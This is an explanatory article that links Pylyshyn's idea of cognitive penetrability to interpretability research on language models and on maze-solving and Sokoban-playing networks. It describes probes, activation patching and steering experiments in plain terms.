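# Whether Internal Computations in Neural Networks Are Sensitive to Stated Beliefs and Goals

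## What the question means and how it is tested inside a network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program does some task well. The network performs many intermediate computations to turn an input into an answer. The results of some computations change sensibly when the input states different facts or sets a different goal, while others are unaffected. Researchers try to identify the computations that change, because these may be where the network represents a belief or a goal.

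The idea comes from psychology. In *Is Vision Continuous with Cognition?* (1999), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that an early part of human vision works independently of what a person believes or wants. He called a process cognitively penetrable if a person's beliefs and goals can alter what it computes "in a semantically coherent way", meaning that the change must bear some logical relation to what the person knows. Solving a crossword, working out whom a pronoun refers to, and working out what caused a noise outside the window are all cognitively penetrable. New information changes how people do these tasks, in a way that its content explains.

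Coherence in this sense is a weaker requirement than correctness. Pylyshyn counted guesses, approximations and rules of thumb as coherent, because the meaning of what the person believes still guides them. He did not count changes that only make the senses more or less sensitive, such as attention boosting the output of certain feature detectors, because the content of a belief has no logical connection to such a change.

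The definition applies to networks with small adjustments. A *stated belief* is a proposition that the input presents as true or attributes to a character or user. The model itself may or may not come to believe it. A *stated goal* is an aim that the input gives the model, rather than one it acquired in training. A computation has *coherent sensitivity* if its result changes in a way that makes sense given what the changed belief or goal means. A *fixed computation* lacks this sensitivity, though its result may vary with other features of the input.

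### A key, a book, a drawer and a box

Suppose a language model receives this text to continue: "The key is in the drawer and the book is in the box. Anna wants the key. To get it for her, open the". The right next word is "drawer". Now let the two objects trade places in some versions of the text, and let Anna want the book in others. That makes four prompts with these correct answers:

| | Anna wants the key | Anna wants the book |
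|---|---|---|
| Key in the drawer, book in the box | drawer | box |
| Key in the box, book in the drawer | box | drawer |

Each row and each column contains one "drawer" and one "box", so someone who knew only where the objects were, or only what Anna wanted, could do no better than guess. A process that always names the key's container gets two of the four right. So does a process that ignores the first sentence and has learned to pair "key" with "drawer" and "book" with "box". The test crosses the locations with the goals because this second process would get every answer right on the top row alone.

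Let L be +1 when the key is in the drawer and −1 when it is in the box. Let G be +1 when Anna wants the key and −1 when she wants the book. The answer is the product L × G, where +1 means "drawer" and −1 means "box". Changing the sign of one factor changes the answer, and changing both leaves it the same.

A trained network's weights do not change while it answers, but they fix only how the whole input leads to the output. That input includes the locations and Anna's wish as well as the question. Changing the locations or the wish therefore changes which function from questions to answers the same weights compute, just as a spreadsheet formula gives a different result when the cells it refers to change. Pylyshyn's definition concerns this change of function, so a network with fixed weights can satisfy it.

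The opposite mistake is to accept any change inside the network as evidence, since almost any change to the prompt produces one. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard language models, two different prompts almost surely produce different internal states at the last word. The distance between the two states is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the weights, and such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weight settings with zero volume. The proof rules out the first case by giving one setting in which the two states differ. Randomly drawn starting weights fall outside the zero-volume set with probability one, and this remains true after ordinary training. The team also compared about 5 billion pairs drawn from 100,000 real prompts and found no pair with the same final state in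 any model they tested. The proof treats activations as exact real numbers, which computers only approximate, but the team also found no matching states in models with coarsely rounded weights.

A stray comma therefore alters the network's internal state, just as moving the key does. Looking at the output probabilities instead does not help much, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how a small modification extends the proof to them. More importantly for what follows, if the final state almost surely determines the whole prompt, then it contains the key's location in nearly every model, competent or not. Finding the location there shows very little without evidence that the network *uses* it, meaning that the information affects what the network later does.

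### What happens inside a transformer

Nearly all the language models in question are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers. The numbers the network computes along the way for a particular input are its *activations*.

Each layer adds to the vector and leaves the earlier contents in the sum. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, and with some rescaling steps left out, layer ℓ computes

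h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)), and then h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′).

The running sum h is the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, and uses them to add a weighted mixture of information from those positions. In these models, no position receives information from words that come after it.

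In the drawer prompt, the model must produce its answer at the final word, "the". The residual stream there starts with only that word's identity and position. Attention must bring in the information needed to prefer "drawer" to "box" from the earlier sentences, and it does so at particular layers. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found that in one small model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, the information for retrieving the right item from a list builds up at the last token in layers 16 to 18. This kind of localisation makes experiments on the inside of a network possible.

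### Changing the input

The simplest experiment changes only the network's input. A researcher writes a prompt, makes a copy that differs in one respect (a *counterfactual input*), and compares the model's answers. What the comparison can reveal depends on what was changed. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should continue with "Rome". Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre changes the landmark and keeps the language the same. Translating the sentence into Italian changes only the language.

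The four drawer prompts are counterfactuals of one another, and no one-factor process can answer all four correctly. A model that does may still be using a shortcut, such as naming the first container mentioned after the wanted object, which requires nothing like a record of where things are. This shortcut fails on "The drawer holds the key and the box holds the book", where the key is in the drawer but the first container after "key" is the box. The table therefore needs many versions that vary the order of mention and add a few irrelevant objects.

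Success across such versions is good evidence that the model as a whole is coherently sensitive to the stated locations and goal, at least for prompts like these, but it does not show which internal computation is responsible. Failure is also ambiguous, because a network might compute the right container in its middle layers and lose that information before the output.

### Reading activations with a probe

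A *probe* is a small model trained to predict some property from a network's activations. For the drawer example, a researcher would run a few thousand variants of the prompt, save the residual stream at the final word in, say, layer 15, and label each saved vector by whether the key was in the drawer. The probe is usually linear, which means it multiplies the vector by a list of learned weights, adds a constant, and uses the sign of the result as its prediction. If it predicts well on prompts it wasn't trained on, the key's location is readable at that layer and position. Other probes could be trained to predict Anna's goal and the answer itself.

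The probe for the answer is the most interesting of these because it can show that the network has combined the two facts. Suppose the network had brought both facts to the final word but had not yet combined them, so that the activation was a constant plus L times one vector plus G times another. No linear probe could then recover the answer, because L and G cancel within each pair of prompts that share an answer, and any linear score would have the same average over the two "drawer" prompts as over the two "box" prompts. If a linear probe does succeed, this indicates that some nonlinear step has already mixed location with goal.

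It does not show that training produced the mixing for that purpose. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews studies in which probes extracted a good deal of information even from networks with random weights, so a randomised copy of the network is a sensible baseline. A probe's accuracy may also reflect its own capacity. John Hewitt and Percy Liang trained probes on randomly assigned labels, which a probe can get right only by memorising them, and proposed subtracting accuracy on these labels from accuracy on the real ones. Linear probes tended to do well on this measure, while more flexible probes often had high accuracy but little left after the subtraction.

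The deeper problem is that a probe can find information the network doesn't use. The probe is trained separately from the network, and nothing in the procedure checks whether later layers use what the probe finds. The experiments Belinkov reviews have mixed results. One team used a probe to adjust a language model's activations and improved its handling of subject–verb agreement, which suggests that the probe had found something the model relied on. Another team erased grammatical properties that probes could read easily and found that the model's predictions did not necessarily get much worse. Low probe accuracy is also weak evidence that information is absent, since it may be present in a form too complicated for the probe.

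### Swapping activations between runs

*Activation patching*, also called an interchange intervention, directly tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. The researcher runs the network on one prompt, the source, and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the network on a second prompt, the base, and overwrites the activation at one chosen layer and position with the saved one. The remaining layers compute as usual, and the researcher checks how the answer changes.

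Take as base the original prompt, with the key in the drawer and Anna wanting the key. Unpatched, the answer is "drawer". The three other prompts can each serve as source, and what the patched run answers depends on what the swapped activation carries:

| Source prompt | If the patch carries the locations | If it carries the goal | If it carries the finished answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects swapped, Anna wants the key | box | drawer | box |
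| Objects as before, Anna wants the book | drawer | box | box |
| Objects swapped, Anna wants the book | box | box | drawer |

Every column is different, so the three results together show what the patch carries. In the bottom row, the source and base runs both give "drawer" when left alone, but a patch that carries only the goal, or only the locations, should produce "box". If the patched run gives "box", the network must have combined the goal from one run with the locations from the other, because neither run gives that answer on its own. However, a patch that carried both the goal and the locations would give the same results as one that carried the finished answer.

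Where the patch goes matters as much as which prompts it connects. The activation at the final word in the last layer comes at the end of the computation, so patching it does little more than transplant the answer. In the first layer, the activation at that word contains little information from earlier words, and patching it should change nothing. The informative layers lie between. Researchers usually patch every layer in turn and measure the effect as a fraction of the difference between the base and source runs. If the network's score for "box" minus its score for "drawer" is −4 in the base run, +4 in the source run and +2 after the patch, the patch has covered 6 of the 8 points, or 75 per cent.

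Gur-Arieh and colleagues applied this principle in tasks that included objects in boxes. In their example, the base prompt pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the source prompt the pairs are shuffled, and the question is about Ann, who is now second in the list and loves pie. If the patch at the last token carries a position in the list, the answer after patching should be "jam", the second item in the base. If it carries the name Ann, the answer should be "ale". If it carries a pointer to the item itself, the answer should be "pie". Earlier work on short lists had favoured position as the explanation. In lists of twenty groups, with three items to a group, position governed the answer at the ends of the list but accounted for only about 20 per cent of the behaviour in the middle, where the name and the pointer had more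 influence. A model combining all three agreed with the networks' predictions 95 per cent of the time. The phrase "the patch carries the locations" can therefore cover several different mechanisms, and prompts with only two objects may not distinguish them.

A successful patch shows that the activation is enough to cause the change in this setting. To test whether the network needs that activation, Heimersheim and Nanda patch in the other direction, from a spoiled prompt into a good one. The two directions can give different results. If two attention heads each bring the key's location to the final word, restoring either one repairs a spoiled run, but spoiling only one does no visible harm. Networks also contain backup components that become active when the usual ones fail; in one study, these made up for about 70 per cent of the loss. Every result holds only for the kind of prompts used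 in the test.

Patching may also change how the network normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often create activations unlike any that arise naturally. For example, if natural activations filled a disc of radius r, combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the topmost point would give a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. Often this is harmless, because later layers ignore the difference. But it can also activate pathways that are inactive on ordinary inputs, and these may produce the answer the researcher predicted. Researchers disagree about how often that happens, as the literature review in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes. A "box" in the bottom row of the table is therefore strong evidence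 of recombination, but not proof that the network recombines things by that route without intervention.

### Adding a direction

*Steering* changes activations without copying them from a particular run. Researchers commonly average the activations from prompts where Anna wants the book, subtract the average from prompts where she wants the key, and add a multiple of the resulting vector while the network processes a new prompt. Barez and colleagues treat a reliable change in behaviour as evidence that the vector's direction has a causal influence.

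The crossed design also helps distinguish a vector that represents a goal from one that merely makes a word more likely. If the vector represents Anna's wanting the book, adding it to a prompt where she wants the key should change "drawer" to "box" when the key is in the drawer, and "box" to "drawer" when the key is in the box. A vector that only raises the probability of "box" would push both answers toward "box", so an experimenter has to test both arrangements of the objects to tell the two apart. Even a vector that passes may affect several things at once or work through an unintended pathway, and a direction that works on one set of prompts often fails on another. Adding a large multiple of the vector also increases the risk of unnatural activations.

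Researchers can also combine a probe with a patch by swapping only the part of the base run's activation that lies along the probe's direction. If the answer then changes as the table predicts, the information was both readable and used. A null result is harder to interpret. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026), a study of boxes whose contents are swapped, used linearly estimated directions and acknowledges that they may understate the mechanism if the network stores the pairings nonlinearly or across several subspaces. Similarly, if swapping the "key in the drawer" direction doesn't change the answer about Anna, the network may still be tracking the key in another way.

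## Mental images and early vision: the test as first applied to people

Pylyshyn could change what people believed or were trying to do, and see which regularities in their behaviour changed as a result. This could help separate regularities that come from how the mind is built from those that come from what a person knows, which would disappear if the person knew something else. He had nothing like activation patching, because psychologists cannot copy a pattern of activity from one person's brain into another's.

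Pylyshyn called the first source the *architecture* of a system, meaning the basic operations available to it and the way it encodes, stores and retrieves information. The second source is *representation*, meaning what the system's internal states are about. A pocket calculator's architecture, for example, sometimes makes the last digit of a long answer off by one, because its registers hold a limited number of digits. This happens whether the user is calculating a tax bill or the height of a tower.

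A theorist who is free to postulate any built-in mechanism can make a model fit almost any data after the fact. Pylyshyn's article *Computation and cognition* (1980) therefore treats a function as one of the mind's fixed, built-in capacities only if goals, beliefs, inferences and tacit knowledge cannot influence it.

### A box that emits pulses

In his essay *What is Cognitive Science?*, Pylyshyn illustrated the distinction with an imaginary sealed box. Someone attaches a recorder to its output wires and sees a stream of electrical pulses, including single and double spikes. When the two occur side by side, the double spike usually comes first. The order reverses only after a special signal, a long pulse followed by a short one, twice in a row. The pattern holds over a long period of observation, and a programmer could easily simulate it.

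The simulation would reveal almost nothing about how the box works. The box is sending English words in Morse code, in which a single short pulse is *e*, two short pulses are *i*, and the repeated long-short signal is *c*. The pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box sends German, which has many words like *ein* and *sie*, the pattern disappears even though the wiring is the same, so the wiring cannot have produced it.

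An observer who recorded the box only while it sent English could not discover this, because the box can do far more than it does in its usual surroundings.

Pylyshyn's example from language compares "John gave the book to Fred because he finished reading it" with "John gave the book to Fred because he wanted to read it". Most readers take "he" to be John in the first sentence and Fred in the second. But if the reader knows that John had promised Fred the book as a reward for finishing it, "he" in the first sentence is probably Fred. This belief about the two characters changes the interpretation without changing the reader's capacity for language. Pylyshyn took this kind of change as a sign of a process that reasons from knowledge, rather than a grammatical mechanism, even though readers are rarely aware of any reasoning.

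### Scanning an imagined map

His most disputed use of the criterion concerned mental imagery. When people picture a scene, their response times often resemble the times they would need to inspect the real thing. In *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information*, Kosslyn, Reiser and Ball (1978) had 11 students memorise a map of a fictional island with seven landmarks. The students practised until they could draw every landmark within 0.64 cm of its true position. They then pictured the map, concentrated on one landmark, heard the name of another, and imagined a speck flying there in a straight line, pressing a button when it arrived. Across the 21 pairs of landmarks, each a different distance apart, average response time rose almost linearly with distance (a correlation of 0.97).

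Kosslyn's group drew a conclusion about the mind's architecture: mental images preserve distances much as pictures do, so attention has to cross more of the image when the second landmark is farther away. If the mind stored the map as something like a list of sentences, the extra distance would not explain the delay, because "the well is 15 centimetres from the hut" takes no longer to look up than "the well is 2 centimetres from the hut".

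Pylyshyn suspected that the students were doing what the experimenters had asked. People know that a moving speck takes longer to travel farther, so they would make an imagined one take longer too. In his group's version of the task, participants first worked with a real map that had lights at the landmarks, where turning on one light put out the others. They then imagined the map and pressed a button whenever they could "see" the next place lit up. Response time was no longer related to distance. Pylyshyn saw this as equivalent to the Morse box switching languages, because the pattern had disappeared when the same mind imagined a different event. He inferred that the original pattern came from people's knowledge of what happens when they scan a picture with their eyes.

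The inference is weaker than the comparison suggests, because Kosslyn's group had already found that the distance effect could disappear. They asked another 11 students to concentrate on one landmark and then judge, as fast as possible, whether a second named object was on the map. The correlation between response time and distance fell to 0.09. Kosslyn and colleagues took this as support for their view, since it suggested that distance matters only when people scan the image.

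Both sides therefore agreed that the effect depends on the task, but disagreed about why. A field's width affects how long it takes to walk across but hardly affects how long it takes to glance across, and the second fact doesn't show that the field has no width. The Morse box keeps transmitting when the language changes, whereas people who imagine lights switching on and off may have stopped scanning. A better test would keep them scanning and change only their beliefs about how long scanning takes. Pylyshyn pointed out that people can imagine scanning as fast or as slowly as they like, but people can also choose how fast to walk, and the time they take still depends on the width of the field.

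Defenders of imagery looked for a task that gave participants less to imitate. Borst and Kosslyn (2008), in *Visual Mental Imagery and Visual Perception*, built on one that Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker had introduced in 1982. People see a pattern of dots, which then vanishes. An arrow appears, and they say whether it points to where a dot had been. Nobody tells them to form or scan an image, yet they take longer when the dot is farther from the arrow. Crowding could also explain this, if distant dots are harder to tell apart from their neighbours. Borst and Kosslyn arranged their arrows so that crowding did not increase with distance, and the effect remained.

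Borst and Kosslyn also compared scanning a mental image with scanning the brief visual trace left by a quarter-second flash. In their first experiment, with 36 people, each extra centimetre added 16 milliseconds when scanning the image and 14 when scanning the trace. In a second experiment, people had to build the image from long-term memory, and the times were 25 and 12 milliseconds, so they scanned the image only about half as fast as the trace. Even so, people who scanned quickly in one task tended to scan quickly in the other (a correlation of 0.85). To explain that by tacit knowledge, people would have to know roughly how fast they themselves scan a fading trace and reproduce that speed, which seems implausible. But Borst and Kosslyn told their participants to visualise the dots, so their version loses the main advantage of Finke and Pinker's design.

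The two sides never settled the debate. Pylyshyn (2002), in *Mental imagery*, conceded that nearly all imagery researchers still held the picture view. Pearson and Kosslyn (2015), in *The heterogeneity of mental representation*, argued from more recent evidence that people can use both picture-like and language-like representations. Pylyshyn, in *Is the "imagery debate" over?*, saw little reason to think that researchers could use brain imaging to choose between such psychological theories.

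### Illusions that survive the truth

Pylyshyn reached the opposite conclusion about vision. From the late 1940s, many psychologists held that beliefs and needs shape perception down to its lowest levels. A 1947 paper by Jerome Bruner inspired about 300 experiments in the following decade. Hungry people were more likely to see food, and people needed a much longer look to recognise an anomalous playing card, such as a black ace of hearts. Pylyshyn accepted that what people *believe* they are looking at depends on what they know and expect. But he denied that knowledge and expectations affect *early vision*, the part of visual processing that works out the shapes and layout of surfaces in three dimensions.

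Illusions are his plainest evidence. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, even to someone who has just measured them. An Ames room is distorted so that one person in it looks much bigger than another, and the illusion persists for people who have built such a room. In both cases, the viewer's true belief about the scene does not change how it looks.

Pylyshyn also drew on recordings from single brain cells, the closest equivalent in this literature to reading a network's activations. David Perrett and colleagues found cells in the temporal cortex of macaque monkeys that fire when an experimenter leaves the room, but not when the experimenter makes similar movements that don't lead to the door. Leaving usually meant nothing to the monkey, but sometimes it brought disappointment or provoked threats. The cells fired equally in every case. They respond to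 a complicated kind of event, but apparently not to its significance for the animal. This evidence supports the thesis but doesn't prove it, because a search of this kind can miss cells that behave differently.

Pylyshyn allowed that beliefs can affect what people report seeing in two ways. They can direct attention before early vision operates, as when someone who expects the key to be in the drawer looks there. They can also affect judgement afterwards. To recognise a woman as Ms Jones, for example, a person needs a visual representation of her, but may also rely on anything they know about Ms Jones's habits and whereabouts.

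It takes some care to separate judgement from seeing in an experiment. In 1982 Irving Biederman and colleagues found that people were better at detecting an object where it belonged: a toaster was easier to detect in a kitchen than in a street. They used a standard measure of sensitivity,

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where a hit is reporting a toaster that is there, a false alarm is reporting one that isn't, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Suppose that in kitchens people report a toaster on 80 per cent of the trials that contain one and 40 per cent of those that don't, while in streets the figures are 60 and 20 per cent. Then d′ is about 1.1 in both places. People see toasters equally well and are just readier to say "toaster" in a kitchen. But if the researcher averages the two false-alarm rates and uses 30 per cent throughout, d′ comes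 out at about 1.4 for kitchens and 0.8 for streets, and the setting seems to have sharpened people's vision. Biederman's team had pooled their false alarms in this way. When Andrew Hollingworth and John Henderson used a separate rate for each condition, the setting affected only people's willingness to say yes.

### Looking intelligent without consulting beliefs

Early vision nevertheless does things that look like reasoning. The image on the retina is flat, and infinitely many three-dimensional scenes could have produced it, yet people nearly always see just one, usually the right one. The nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz explained this as unconscious inference from knowledge of the world. Pylyshyn preferred an explanation that David Marr and others had developed in computer vision. In it, the visual system can produce only interpretations that satisfy certain *natural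 constraints*, assumptions that hold in most ordinary surroundings. Evolution could have built these in, so the system doesn't need to store them as facts and reason from them.

Rigidity is one such constraint. If dots on a screen move as points on a rigid object would, people see a solid object turning in depth. Shimon Ullman proved that three views of four points, not all in one plane, are enough to determine their arrangement in space if the distances between them stay the same. A visual system that assumes rigidity can therefore recover the shape from very little information. Helmholtz's theory and Marr's both predict that people will see the object, but they differ over what should happen when viewers know the object isn't there. Viewers in these experiments know that the screen is flat. If they were reasoning from their beliefs, this ought to rule out a solid object, but they still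 see depth.

The constraints that Pylyshyn describes are also oddly selective. They mostly concern light and geometry, and the solidity of objects seems not to be among them. The Ames window is a trapezoidal frame that turns in full circles but appears to swing back and forth. If an experimenter fixes a rigid rod through it, people see the rod go all the way round while the frame swings, so they see the rod pass through the solid frame. Every viewer knows that this is impossible, and a process with access to general knowledge would presumably have rejected the interpretation.

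### Objections to the criterion

Because Pylyshyn allowed belief to act both before and after early vision, he could in principle attribute any apparent counterexample to one of those stages. One such result comes from a study of fragmented pictures, which look like scattered blotches until the viewer makes out an object. Only 9 per cent of people saw the object if nobody had told them there was anything to find. Telling people what class of object to expect made them more likely to recognise it, though no faster. Pylyshyn did not count this as penetration of early vision, even though a hint with content had improved recognition. His defence requires some independent way to tell the stages apart. He admitted that nobody knew precisely where in the brain early vision takes place, and that the usual measures were too coarse to separate seeing an object from identifying it. Researchers who study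 networks are better placed to separate stages, since they can patch any layer they choose.

Whether attention is a form of cognitive penetration depends on what counts as cognition, what counts as perception, and what kind of causal influence cognition must have on perception. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about all three, as *Cognitive Penetration and Attention* points out. Pylyshyn's reason for excluding attention is clearest when attention selects a place. Someone who believes the key is in the drawer has reason to look there, but what they then see depends on what is in the drawer. His reason is less convincing when attention selects some features of an ambiguous figure over others, because that selection can determine which of two things the person sees.

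Under this criterion, one coherent change is enough to show that a regularity depends on knowledge or goals, but no set of experiments can establish that nothing a person believes could alter a process. Resistance to new information also doesn't show that a process is innate, and Pylyshyn himself allowed that people may acquire some of their capacities through practice.

### From people to networks

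Applying the test to a neural network raises two difficulties that were less pressing with people. Pylyshyn assumed that telling or showing people things changes what they believe. This is usually a safe assumption, since people normally believe a plain statement from a trustworthy source. With a network, an experimenter first has to show that a prompt has a similar effect.

Pylyshyn's lecture example suggests a way to find out. His audience came because they believed there would be a talk. A differently worded announcement would also have brought them, but the same announcement would have failed if they had thought it was a practical joke. By analogy, rewording a stated belief should leave its effect on a model unchanged, and a good reason to discount the statement should remove the effect. A model could pass both checks and still be tracking only what is true according to the text. It may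 also retain facts memorised in training when the prompt contradicts them, much as a person can understand a claim without accepting it. Similarly, people in the imagery experiments imagined a light at the lighthouse without believing that one was on.

The other difficulty is where to draw the line between architecture and knowledge. This is easy for the Morse box, whose wiring is separate from the text, but a trained network has no agreed boundary. If its architecture is only the arrangement of layers that programmers wrote down, then everything in the weights counts as knowledge, including habits that no prompt can change. If its architecture includes the weights, then a memorised fact such as the capital of France is part of the architecture. Training produces both habits and facts through the same adjustments to the weights. It could also build in something like the rigidity constraint,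 so that the network gives sensible answers without using any fact in its input.

The term "fixed computation" leaves open whether the computation resembles a built-in feature, such as the length of a calculator's register, or a conviction that the prompt failed to change.

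## Maze and Sokoban networks: goals and plans learned in training

A network that has never received an instruction can still acquire something like a goal, because training rewards some outcomes and not others. Two small networks, one that moves through mazes and one that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban, illustrate what such a goal, or a plan for reaching it, could look like inside a network. Because neither network takes text as input, experimenters cannot instruct it to pursue a different goal, but they can change the layout of the grid or edit the activations.

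### Cheese in the top-right corner

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained the maze network by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which actions that lead to reward become more likely. At each step the network receives an image of the whole maze and chooses a move for an agent that starts in the bottom-left corner. Reaching a piece of cheese earned 10 points and ended the round. In every training maze the cheese lay in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. The network could therefore have learned to seek either the cheese or the top-right corner, because during training both goals required moving in almost the same direction.

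In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) separated cheese-seeking from corner-seeking by studying mazes with the cheese away from the corner. They looked at about 5,200 mazes with a *decision square*, where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 71 per cent of them. In the rest, it often ignored the cheese and kept heading for the corner.

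A statistical model that used three distances correctly predicted whether the agent would go for the cheese 82 per cent of the time. The agent was less likely to do so if the cheese was far from the corner, many steps from the decision square, or far from the decision square in a straight line. The effect of straight-line distance is surprising because, with walls in the way, it is a poor measure of how long the trip takes. Mini and colleagues inferred that seeing the cheese nearby triggers the pursuit, but the evidence for this is thin. Leaving out straight-line distance lowered the model's accuracy only from 82.4 to 81.7 per cent, and its estimated effect has opposite signs in two of the regressions they report. The effect was zero in three of twelve related networks trained with the cheese in smaller or larger regions.

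### Editing the channels that track the cheese

The maze network is convolutional, which means each layer applies the same small set of weights at every position of a grid. Its activations form a stack of grids, called channels, that line up with the maze. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 numbers, or 32,768 activations. Mini's team looked at pictures of these channels and found 11 whose high values follow the cheese when it moves.

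They then patched these 11 channels from one maze into another. The agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the source maze, and in 11 per cent when only the rest of the maze differed. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the cheese's position.

The effect was weaker when averaged over every open square in 30 mazes. The patch changed the action probabilities by 1.26 per cent when the cheese's position was random and by 0.88 per cent when it was the same. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54 and 0.60 per cent. The difference for the cheese channels is in the expected direction but small, perhaps because the cheese's position doesn't affect the best move at most squares.

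The team could also redirect the agent without a source maze. Setting a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 often made the agent ignore the real cheese and walk to the matching part of the maze. To measure this they removed the cheese, chose a target square t steps away, and combined the probabilities of the correct moves along the shortest path:

P = (π₁ × π₂ × … × πₜ)^(1/t)

P is a typical probability of making the right move at each step. In 13-by-13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average P of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. These averages make the method look somewhat more effective than it is. At 0.695 per step, the chance of walking a ten-step path without a mistake is under 3 per cent, although an agent can recover from a wrong turn.

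Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. The edits also worked less well the farther the target was from the path to the top-right corner. When the team patched in channels from a maze with cheese at the bottom right, the agent usually went to the top right anyway.

### Where the cheese is and whether to pursue it

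In the example of Anna and the key, the answer depended on where the objects were and what Anna wanted. Most of Mini and colleagues' results suggest that the cheese channels carry a location, although they describe the channels as representing a goal. The clearest evidence comes from a steering vector, which they made by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with it. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, and in many mazes it had the same effect as hiding the cheese. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, whereas a vector that represented the pursuit of cheese should work wherever the cheese is.

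So editing channel 55 is more like moving the key to another container than changing what Anna wants. The tendency to approach whatever these channels mark is probably stored in the weights of later layers, which the edits don't change.

The team also made a vector for the top-right corner by comparing each maze with a copy whose reachable squares extended farther into that corner. Adding it made the agent more likely to head there, but subtracting it didn't make the agent less likely to. Adding the cheese vector also didn't make the agent pursue cheese more. If either vector controlled the strength of a goal, it should have worked in both directions.

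### A map of future pushes

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four target squares on an eight-by-eight grid with walls. The player cannot pull a box, so a careless push can make the level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues designed a network that plays Sokoban well without a simulator of the game or a search procedure. The network has three layers, each with a memory laid out like the board. It runs through all three layers three times before every move, and each run is called a *tick*.

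Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network of this kind that solved 97 per cent of new levels. They then trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either label could also be "never". Both properties depend on what the agent does later, so nobody can label the squares correctly until the game is over.

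Each probe read only the 32 numbers that one layer stored at the square it was making a prediction about. The researchers scored the probes with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a probe finds most cases of a class and rarely predicts that class by mistake. For the four directions in which a box could move, probes on the second layer scored 0.91 to 0.93, while probes that read the board itself, including the eight neighbouring squares, scored only about 0.4. The agent's own steps were harder to predict, with scores of 0.80 to 0.84 in the third layer.

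Probes trained to predict the agent's move a given number of steps ahead did only slightly better than probes trained on the board itself. The network therefore seems to store its plan as directions attached to squares on the board rather than as a list of moves. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that, on harder levels, a similar probe could predict over 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps in advance.

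### How the arrows grow

Reading the probes after every tick shows the plan developing. Lines of arrows extend forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time, until they meet. Plans sometimes change as they form. In one level, the arrows first led two boxes to the same target, then a few ticks later led one of them to another target. In others, the network dropped a short route on which the agent could not have got behind the box to push it, and switched to a longer one. Bush's team picked these examples from levels they had designed, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

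*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found much of the mechanism in the weights. Of the 96 channels in the three layers, 59 hold parts of planned paths. Most of these correspond to a direction, so a high value at a square in a "right" channel means that a box or the agent will move right from there. Some weights copy this value to the next square in the same direction, and weaker ones start a turn. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along the path and erase it. Where two directions compete at one square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. When the researchers removed the weights connecting "down" and "right", two equally good routes for a box both stayed active.

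They also tested whether the network depends on the path channels by erasing the information these channels had stored from earlier steps. This reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent. The larger number of path channels therefore explains only part of the difference.

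If experimenters hold the agent still for a few steps at the start, the network keeps computing and its plan improves: the arrows better predict what the agent later does. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) report that six such steps raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7 per cent. In the levels that the agent solved only with this extra time, it otherwise pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. The trained agent also sometimes walks in circles before touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Holding it still for six steps removed about three quarters of the early circling, which suggests that the circling gives the network time to compute.

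### Making the agent carry out another plan

Bush and colleagues tested whether the arrows guide the agent, using levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a longer one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the agent's memory at squares along the short route, and the vector for the desired direction at the start of the longer route. An edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the longer route. The table shows the percentage of successes in 200 levels of each kind, for these vectors and for random vectors of similar size.

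| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Results varied widely between random vectors, so almost any disturbance on the short route may sometimes send the agent the other way. Much of the edits' success also depended on the "never" vectors, particularly for the agent's own path, where edits without them succeeded much less often.

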